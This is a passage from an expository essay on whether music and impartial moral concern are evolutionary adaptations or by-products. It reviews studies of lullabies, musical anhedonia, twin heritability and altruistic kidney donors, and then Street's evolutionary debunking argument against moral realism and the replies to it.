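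Some kinds of music are also less universal than they seemed. In 2025 Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported that the Northern Aché, who used to live as hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, do not dance and do not sing to their babies. Parents calm babies with playful talk and funny faces instead. Singh and Hill think the Aché once had dances and lullabies and lost them. If people had a strong built-in tendency to dance or to sing to babies, the Aché should have started again without being taught. A single society isn't enough to rule out a tendency that needs some encouragement to develop, but the Aché case suggests that people learn these practices from each other.

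### Babies and lullabies

Babies have had little time to learn about music, so their reactions are useful evidence. In 2021 Constance Bainbridge, Mila Bertolo and colleagues played 144 American babies lullabies and other kinds of songs from foreign societies. The babies relaxed more during the lullabies, as measured by their heart rate, their pupils and the sweat on their skin. This was true throughout the first year of life, so the response didn't seem to depend on how much music they had heard.

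This may be an inborn response to soft, slow, smooth sounds in general rather than to lullabies in particular. Parents also make such sounds when they soothe a baby by talking. Lullabies could suit babies because parents keep singing the songs that work, and their children may sing the same songs to their own babies. After enough generations, lullabies in different societies would sound alike and calm babies who had never heard them, without any genetic change that made babies like lullabies.

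The theory of parental attention has passed a stricter test. A mother's other children may not carry the father's genes, so selection can favour genes that make a baby more demanding only when it inherits them from its father. In Prader-Willi syndrome, several genes that normally work only when inherited from the father are inactive. Babies with the syndrome demand unusually little, so Mehr and colleagues expected people with it to need less music to be satisfied. In 2017 they compared 39 people with the syndrome to 589 others and found that the heart rates of those with the syndrome fell more while listening to music.

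Hardly anyone would have looked for this without the theory, so it is better evidence than a result explained only afterwards. But the syndrome also affects appetite, learning and much else, and the participants were listening to recordings, not to their mothers. The finding needs repeating, preferably with other calming sounds, to see whether the effect is specific to music.

Rhythm also appears early. Savage and colleagues cite evidence that newborns can perceive a beat, although children take years to learn to move in time with one. Some parrots can move to a beat too. In 2009 Aniruddh Patel and colleagues showed that a cockatoo called Snowball danced faster or slower as they changed the speed of its favourite song. Wild cockatoos don't dance in groups to a beat, so the ability presumably didn't evolve for that purpose. It may be a by-product of the brain connections that let parrots imitate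 sounds. People imitate sounds too, and might have acquired their sense of rhythm in the same way.

### People whom music leaves cold

A few people get no pleasure from music, though they hear it normally and enjoy other things. Researchers call this specific musical anhedonia, and McGill University estimates that it affects three to five per cent of the population. Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues (2014), in *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia*, identified a group of such people who were neither depressed nor generally unable to feel pleasure. Their bodies showed the usual signs of excitement at the chance of winning money, but not at music that others enjoyed.

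*Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* (2016) looked for the cause in the brains of 45 people, divided into three groups of 15 by how much they enjoyed music. While being scanned, they rated musical excerpts and gambled for money. In the group that didn't enjoy music, the nucleus accumbens responded less than usual to music but normally to gambling. Activity there was also less closely linked to activity in the right auditory cortex, which processes sound. In people who enjoyed music more than average, the link was unusually strong.

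It is less clear whether the physical wiring differs. In *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia*, Loui, Patterson and colleagues (2017) compared a 53-year-old man, BW, with 46 people whose average age was 20. He scored almost six standard deviations below them on a questionnaire about musical pleasure. The bundle of fibres between his left auditory region and left accumbens was also smaller than theirs (p = 0.03). But Loui and colleagues measured ten bundles, and ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The age difference might also explain some of the results. Nor was BW's indifference limited to music. He gave the joyless answer to about 91 per cent of the questions about pleasure in sounds, compared with 22 per cent of the other questions.

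Brain scans of people with musical anhedonia show a weak link between perception and the general reward system, both of which do other jobs. *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music* proposes that all rewards depend partly on links like this, so music may not be special. The condition is therefore not clear evidence that the brain has a mechanism for enjoying music, though such a mechanism would count against the by-product view. A selective loss also doesn't show that selection built what was lost. After some strokes, people can still see, speak and even write but can no longer read, and writing is far too recent for a reading system to have evolved.

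Even the enjoyment of music has separable parts. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* reports that people with musical anhedonia still feel a pleasurable urge to move to a good rhythm.

### What 9,169 twins enjoyed

*Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues, 2025) used a similar questionnaire with 9,169 Swedish twins, including 2,305 complete pairs. The questionnaire asked about five kinds of enjoyment, such as being moved by music, discovering new music and feeling close to others through it. Total scores correlated at 0.55 between identical twins and 0.24 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.62, which is too high because genes can't account for more than the full 0.55 correlation between identical twins. A fuller model fitted to the data gave 0.54.

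Bignardi and colleagues also tested whether the genes that influence musical enjoyment affect musical hearing or the enjoyment of rewards in general. Many of the twins had taken tests of melody, pitch and rhythm, and most had answered questions about how strongly they respond to rewards. When the researchers removed the genetic influences that these measures shared with musical enjoyment, a heritability of 0.38 remained, about 70 per cent of the original 0.54. Of the original heritability, 12 per cent was shared with musical hearing and 18 per cent with general sensitivity to reward.

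This fits the possibility that selection acted separately on the enjoyment of music, as Bignardi and colleagues cautiously suggest. But genes that don't affect those two measures aren't necessarily specific to music, because they might also affect how much people enjoy poetry or a beautiful voice, which the study didn't measure. Musical enjoyment, like a political attitude, could also be heritable without being built in.

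The genes that affect musical hearing overlapped more with those that affect feeling close to others through music (a genetic correlation of 0.49) than with those for any other kind of enjoyment. This seems to favour social bonding. However, *Dimensions of music use motivations*, another twin study, found that social reasons for using music were the least heritable of those it examined, at 0.38. They were also the only reasons that growing up in the same family seemed to affect. By one measure, a model that left out genes fitted them best.

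### A motive that needs no purpose

These findings neither rule out selection for music nor require it. By-product theories explain a good deal with mechanisms that people need for other purposes, and culture can explain much of the rest. Singers repeat the songs that audiences like and drop or change the others, so music can come to fit the brain very closely within a few generations. The close fit of an eye to its function is good evidence of natural selection, but a close fit between music and the brain is much weaker evidence because people constantly change music to suit themselves.

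Music also differs from salt in that no known bodily shortage makes people need it, and people with musical anhedonia are otherwise healthy. But music can compete with other rewards. *Brain Connectivity Networks and the Aesthetic Experience of Music* describes an experiment in which Valorie Salimpoor and colleagues let people spend money on songs they had never heard. The more active the nucleus accumbens was while people listened to a clip, the more they were willing to pay for the song. The reward system evidently assigns value to songs, whether or not singing helped any of our ancestors have more children.

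People value music in the narrower sense as well. A cellist may practise for hours when she doesn't feel like it, because she thinks playing well is worth the effort. If she learned that her love of music began as a side effect of an interest in voices, she would have no obvious reason to stop playing. BW describes his indifference to music as socially debilitating. That may be largely because the people around him care about music so much.

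## Impartial concern for everyone, and what its origin implies

The cellist can love music without thinking that people who are indifferent to it are mistaken. Moral values usually do involve that kind of judgment. Someone who thinks a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's generally thinks that anyone who denies this is mistaken. So if she learned that her conviction was a side effect of evolution, she would have more reason than the cellist to ask whether to keep it.

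In its strict form, impartial concern counts everyone's welfare equally, including that of people on the other side of the world and, for many who hold it, animals. It is hard to see how natural selection could have favoured this, since strangers are not kin and often can't return help. Hardly anyone lives by the strict form, but a few people come close enough for researchers to study.

### Giving a kidney to a stranger

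*Choosing Not to Eat Meat* estimates that more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States gave a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022. They had major surgery for someone they would probably never meet. Some donors cite their faith, and others a utilitarian aim of doing as much good as possible. A healthy person can live with one kidney, so the donor loses far less than the recipient gains.

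Most people are less generous to others the more distant they are. To measure this, psychologists ask people to imagine a list of 100 others, from the closest at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100, and to say how much money they would give up so that person number *N* could have a fixed sum. In 2006 Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin found that the answers fit a simple formula:

amount given up = *V* ÷ (1 + *kN*)

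Here *V* is the most a person would give up for anyone, and *k* is how quickly generosity falls with distance. If *V* is 80 dollars and *k* is 0.05, the person gives up about 76 dollars for the closest friend and 13 for number 100. If *k* is 0.005, the person gives up about 53 dollars for number 100. Someone with a *k* of zero would give up the same amount for each of the hundred people. In 2017 Kruti Vekaria and colleagues reported that generosity falls much more slowly with distance in people who have given a kidney to a stranger.

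Their brains also differ on average from other people's. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned 19 such donors and 20 other people. The right amygdala, a small structure that responds to threats and to signs of fear in others, was larger in the donors and reacted more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. Earlier studies had found the opposite in people with psychopathic traits, who tend to be indifferent to suffering.

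Donors also seem to respond more similarly to their own distress and a stranger's than other people do. Kristin Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found this in 2018 when they compared 25 donors with 27 other people. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* looked at finer patterns of brain activity while people waited for pain, felt it, and watched a stranger do both. The donors' patterns for their own fear and the stranger's were more alike than other people's. When the researchers prompted everyone to empathise, the donors still differed from the others in their response to the stranger's fear, but not to the stranger's pain. Other people may be able to share a stranger's pain about as well as donors do, but do it less readily.

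Donors don't seem to be holding down a strong selfish desire, as the unwilling addict has to hold down a craving. In 2023, Shawn Rhoads and colleagues scanned 77 people, some of them donors, during choices about sharing money. They found no sign that the donors were working harder to overcome selfishness. The donors differed instead in brain areas, including the amygdala, whose activity followed how much each person valued other people's gains.

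These samples are small, and researchers scanned the donors after the operation, so donating could have caused some of the differences. Hospitals also turn away volunteers who are unwell or very anxious, which may make the remaining donors unusual in other ways. No one has found a brain region specific to impartial concern. *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a review, reports that altruistic choices engage a network spread across the brain. That network includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also helps people make ordinary choices, such as which restaurant to go to.

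Donors' opinions are less unusual than their actions. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* (Amormino, Ploe and Marsh, 2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people. The donors were more concerned about harm, but no more concerned about the questionnaire's other moral matters. They agreed more with the utilitarian idea of helping people impartially, but no more with the idea of harming some people to benefit others. The two groups had much the same basic values, which surprised the researchers.

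*Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns*, which covers 347 altruists of six kinds, argues that their acts are too rare to come from learned norms. For each kind of altruism, fewer than one American in two million acts this way in a given year. But widely taught norms can still produce rare acts. Millions of people hear in church that they should love their neighbour, and a few may take this much more seriously than the rest.

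### Reasoning that goes further than it needed to

The biologist Francisco Ayala argued that a moral sense requires three abilities: foreseeing the results of our actions, judging some results better than others, and choosing what to do. We don't blame a toddler who fires a gun, because the toddler doesn't know what pulling the trigger will do. Ayala thought selection favoured these abilities not for morality itself but for other uses, such as making tools, which requires people to imagine a tool's use before it exists. He thought that anyone with all three abilities will inevitably make moral judgements, but that the content of moral codes comes from culture.

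Foresight, evaluation and choice are also the last three steps of Pugh's decision system, and a burglar uses all of them to plan a theft. Ayala may have explained why people can judge actions morally, but his account does not by itself explain why they do so, or why anyone's concern would extend to strangers.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2008 that people have no innate moral faculty, only emotions such as anger, disgust and sadness, along with memory, imitation and an understanding of other minds. In his view, parents turn these into morality when a child has hurt someone, by punishing the child, withdrawing affection or pointing out how the victim feels. Guilt, for example, could be sadness that a child has learned to feel about hurting others. Prinz doubts that even a general rule against harm is innate, because some societies have accepted headhunting, cannibalism or fights to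 the death as entertainment.

This variety is good evidence against an inborn concern for everyone. It is weaker evidence against an inborn concern for family and friends, since headhunters generally spared their own people. Upbringing can't be the whole explanation either, because children sometimes apply what they have learned in ways their parents didn't intend. In 2010 Karen Hussar and Paul Harris interviewed children aged six to ten who had become vegetarians although their families ate meat. All of them talked about the suffering of animals. Their parents had presumably taught them that hurting others is wrong, and the children had applied this to the animals their families ate.

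In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Singer (1981) argues that impartial concern comes from extensions of this kind. He argues that our ancestors lived in groups and restrained their behaviour towards one another before they could reason, so reasoning changed who received concern but did not create it. A hunter who takes the best meat can't persuade the others by saying that he wants it. He has to offer a reason they could accept, such as that whoever makes the kill chooses first, and the same reason then applies when someone else makes the kill. People who are used to justifying themselves in this way can go on to ask why the reasons should apply only within their tribe, or their species.

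Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go when they stepped on. Mathematics developed in a similar way. People learned to count for practical purposes, and some of their descendants proved theorems about prime numbers that had no survival value. As an example from ethics, Singer cites Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in the United States. Myrdal thought that more public discussion and greater mobility were already weakening racist attitudes. That fits Singer's theory, but white Americans who moved around also met more black Americans, and this contact may have changed their attitudes as much as discussion did.

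A more serious difficulty is that people can reason consistently without becoming impartial. "All parents should put their own children first" gives every parent the same permission, so it passes the test that Singer's hunter has to pass. People who notice an inconsistency can also remove it by caring less. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.83 on average, and those who read figures about millions of people gave $1.17. The researchers told other participants about this tendency before asking them to give. Donations for the girl fell to $1.36, while donations for the millions hardly changed.

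### Reputation, religion and empathy

Impartial concern might also come from motives that need less reasoning, such as the wish for admiration. That wish could persist where it no longer benefits anyone, as in one-off anonymous games. Onlookers can also admire kindness to an animal, even though the animal can't repay it. But the wish for admiration doesn't explain well why people donate kidneys to strangers. For decades, many transplant centres turned away people who offered to do this because doctors suspected them of mental illness, and there are much easier ways to gain a good reputation.

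Cultural selection may explain why teachings that include everyone are so common. A religion that welcomes converts from any nation can grow faster than one that belongs to a single tribe, and merchants who treat foreigners fairly get more trade. This explanation requires no genes for impartiality, but it predicts concern for possible converts and customers better than it predicts concern for animals or for people who will never join or buy anything.

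The brain studies fit best with empathy that extends further than usual. Feelings that evolved in response to the distress of children and companions might also respond to strangers, as the girl's tenderness did to the puppy. But people feel more empathy for some people than for others, as the donations for one seven-year-old show. Most kidney donors also don't see the recipient before they volunteer, so the amygdala has no frightened face to respond to. Empathy may explain why they care so much about suffering, but they probably also need to believe that suffering matters when they can't see it. They could get that belief from teaching or reasoning.

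### Street's dilemma

On any of these accounts, evolution shaped at least some of the feelings and abilities behind impartial concern. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that such a history is a serious problem for evaluative realism. Realists hold that some things are good or bad, right or wrong, independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements. According to realists, Hitler would have been depraved even if everyone had admired him after unlimited reflection. Antirealists can also say that someone's judgement is mistaken, but only by a standard that ultimately comes from people's attitudes.

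Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, to do more for their own children than for strangers, and to repay kindness. Creatures that thought the opposite would fail to avoid danger, neglect their young and attack their allies, so they would leave few descendants.

She doesn't think genes contain these judgements. She thinks selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that these later influenced the judgements people put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, we would probably judge infanticide differently.

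Realists then have to say how selection is related to the evaluative truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street argues, letting selection shape our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Most of our values would probably be wrong, because selection would have pushed them in directions unrelated to the truth and the number of possible values is enormous.

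A realist might answer that people have spent thousands of years correcting their values by reasoning. Street accepts that reasoning has changed values a great deal, but she points out that people always test some values against others. Someone who gives up revenge because it causes suffering is relying on the judgement that suffering is bad. If selection distorted all the values we started with, it also distorted the ones we use to correct the others.

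Realists may say instead that selection favoured people who could recognise what was truly valuable, much as it favoured people who could recognise a predator. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and argues that there is a better one. People who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after their children, whether or not the thought was true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because it is hard to say what would happen to an animal that failed to notice an independent moral truth, while we know what happens to one that fails to notice a predator.

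Her explanation also covers values that many people now reject. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, and selection could have produced this bias because group members were more likely to be relatives or to return a favour. A realist who thinks the bias is wrong can't say that people have it because they recognised a truth.

Street concludes that things are valuable because creatures value them. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Creatures then began to value things, and those that valued their own survival and their young tended to survive. She thinks people can still be wrong about what they have reason to do. On one version of antirealism, a man who thinks foreigners deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after weighing it against the facts and everything else he values.

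This argument doesn't depend on genes. Street says that any good causal explanation of our values creates the same problem for realists, as long as it covers enough of those values and doesn't appeal to evaluative truths. Prinz's explanation would meet these conditions, so a realist gains nothing by showing that a value came from upbringing instead of selection.

### Does impartiality escape?

Street's examples are values about survival, family and returning favours, where the case that natural selection shaped them is strongest. That case is much weaker for impartial concern, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to use this to defend moral realism in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They start from a problem that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick could not solve. It seemed to him rational to pursue one's own greatest good, and equally rational to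 give everyone's good the same weight, but he could find no way to choose between these principles when they conflicted.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution can help decide between self-interest and universal benevolence. Selection explains why people find it obvious that they should favour themselves and their families, so its seeming obvious is poor evidence that they should. Selection doesn't explain why anyone finds universal benevolence obvious. They think people recognise that principle through a general ability to reason, which selection favoured for its other benefits. Darwin had suggested that if people lived like hive bees, mothers would think it right to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on particular rules of common sense, but not on a principle as abstract as benevolence.

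We can put the argument in terms of probability. When we learn that people find a principle obvious, the odds that it is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance they would find it obvious if it were true ÷ chance they would find it obvious if it were false)

Suppose selection would have made partiality seem obvious to 90 per cent of people whether or not it was justified. The fact that it seems obvious then doesn't change the odds that it is justified. So an evolutionary explanation can only take away a reason for holding a belief, not show that the belief is false, as Kahane stresses in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). The obviousness of universal benevolence is better evidence only if people are more likely to find the principle obvious if it is true than if it is false. Ruling out selection does not establish this, because a religious upbringing could also make the principle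 seem obvious whether or not it is true.

Other philosophers doubt that benevolence withstands evolutionary debunking any better than self-interest does. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that both are open to the same kind of debunking. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, holds that neither principle is more vulnerable than the other. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which shares its title with de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article, Crisp (2025) argues that selection should have favoured people who cared about their relatives and allies as well as themselves. Egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good, is therefore also far from what selection would produce. An egoist could add that arithmetic is useful for survival too, and people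 don't doubt it for that reason.

Crisp now has more doubts about egoism, but these doubts don't depend on egoism's evolutionary origin. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants let good things go to waste for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The wasteful inhabitants seem to him more clearly irrational.

Kahane's main objection is that the argument would also discredit beliefs that utilitarians need. Universal benevolence requires counting everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To act on it, people need other beliefs, such as that pain is bad. Natural selection explains that belief about as well as any, since an animal that enjoyed being injured would be less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. Some unusual views of the good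 life might survive, such as the view that it consists of ascetic contemplation, but few utilitarians would want to base their theory on those.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that anyone who thinks carefully can see that pain is bad. But many parents would say it is just as clear that they have special duties to their children. Sidgwick denied that those duties are self-evident, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of people would disagree with Sidgwick.

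Several realists have also replied that if we assume pain really is bad, then selection led people to a true belief about it, even though it did so only because pain usually accompanies injury. Defenders of this reply answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see. Kahane leaves open whether the reply works. If it does, a parent can just as well start by assuming that parents owe more to their own children, and the argument against partiality fails.

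Street would give up the idea that pain is bad independently of our attitudes. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If a sensation is pain only when the person minds it, its badness depends partly on that attitude. If it can be pain even when the person enjoys it, that person seems to have no reason to want it to stop. On her view, an evolutionary explanation doesn't undermine the badness of pain, but the same is true of a parent's partiality.

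### Letters and photographs

Realists could accept that selection never favoured an ability to recognise moral truth and say that this ability arose as a by-product of some other ability, as skill in astrophysics did. Street replies that if the other ability had nothing to do with evaluative truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence for it to reveal such truths, as if the eye had appeared as a side effect of something unrelated to sight. If it did have something to do with evaluative truth, realists must explain why selection favoured it, which is the same problem they faced originally.

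The comparison with the eye assumes that recognising evaluative truths takes a specialised ability. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would deny this, because they think general reasoning is enough, as it is in mathematics. But mathematicians can check one another's proofs, and engineers can see whether a bridge stands up. Careful thinkers have disagreed about impartiality for centuries without finding any similar test. Crisp thinks philosophers should suspend judgement about their own theories if they recognise that their opponents are equally capable.

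By-products can be reliable or unreliable. A kitchen scale made for flour also weighs letters accurately, because letters have weight. It can weigh an old family photograph too, but the reading doesn't show what the photograph is worth. Similarly, reasoning that evolved to deal with food, tools and other people might find truths about value, or it might produce confident answers when there are no such truths to find. To tell which, we would first have to know whether independent truths about value exist, and Street and the realists disagree about that.

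Being a by-product therefore helps the case for impartial concern only a little. It answers the objection that people would hold the belief whether or not it was true, because it helped their ancestors reproduce, but it gives no reason to think the belief is true. It doesn't count against the belief either, since a belief can be useless for reproduction and still be correct.

If Street is right, the origin of impartial concern matters even less. A woman who gives her kidney to a stranger is right by her own standards if her concern survives comparison with everything else she values. The same is true of her neighbour, who would give a kidney to his daughter but not to a stranger. Kahane thinks universal benevolence is extremely hard to defend on this kind of view, because so many people's feelings favour partiality. The donor could still point out to her neighbour that he already thinks suffering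 is bad whoever it happens to, and ask why it should matter less at a distance. But if he thinks this over carefully and still puts his daughter first, he need not be mistaken.
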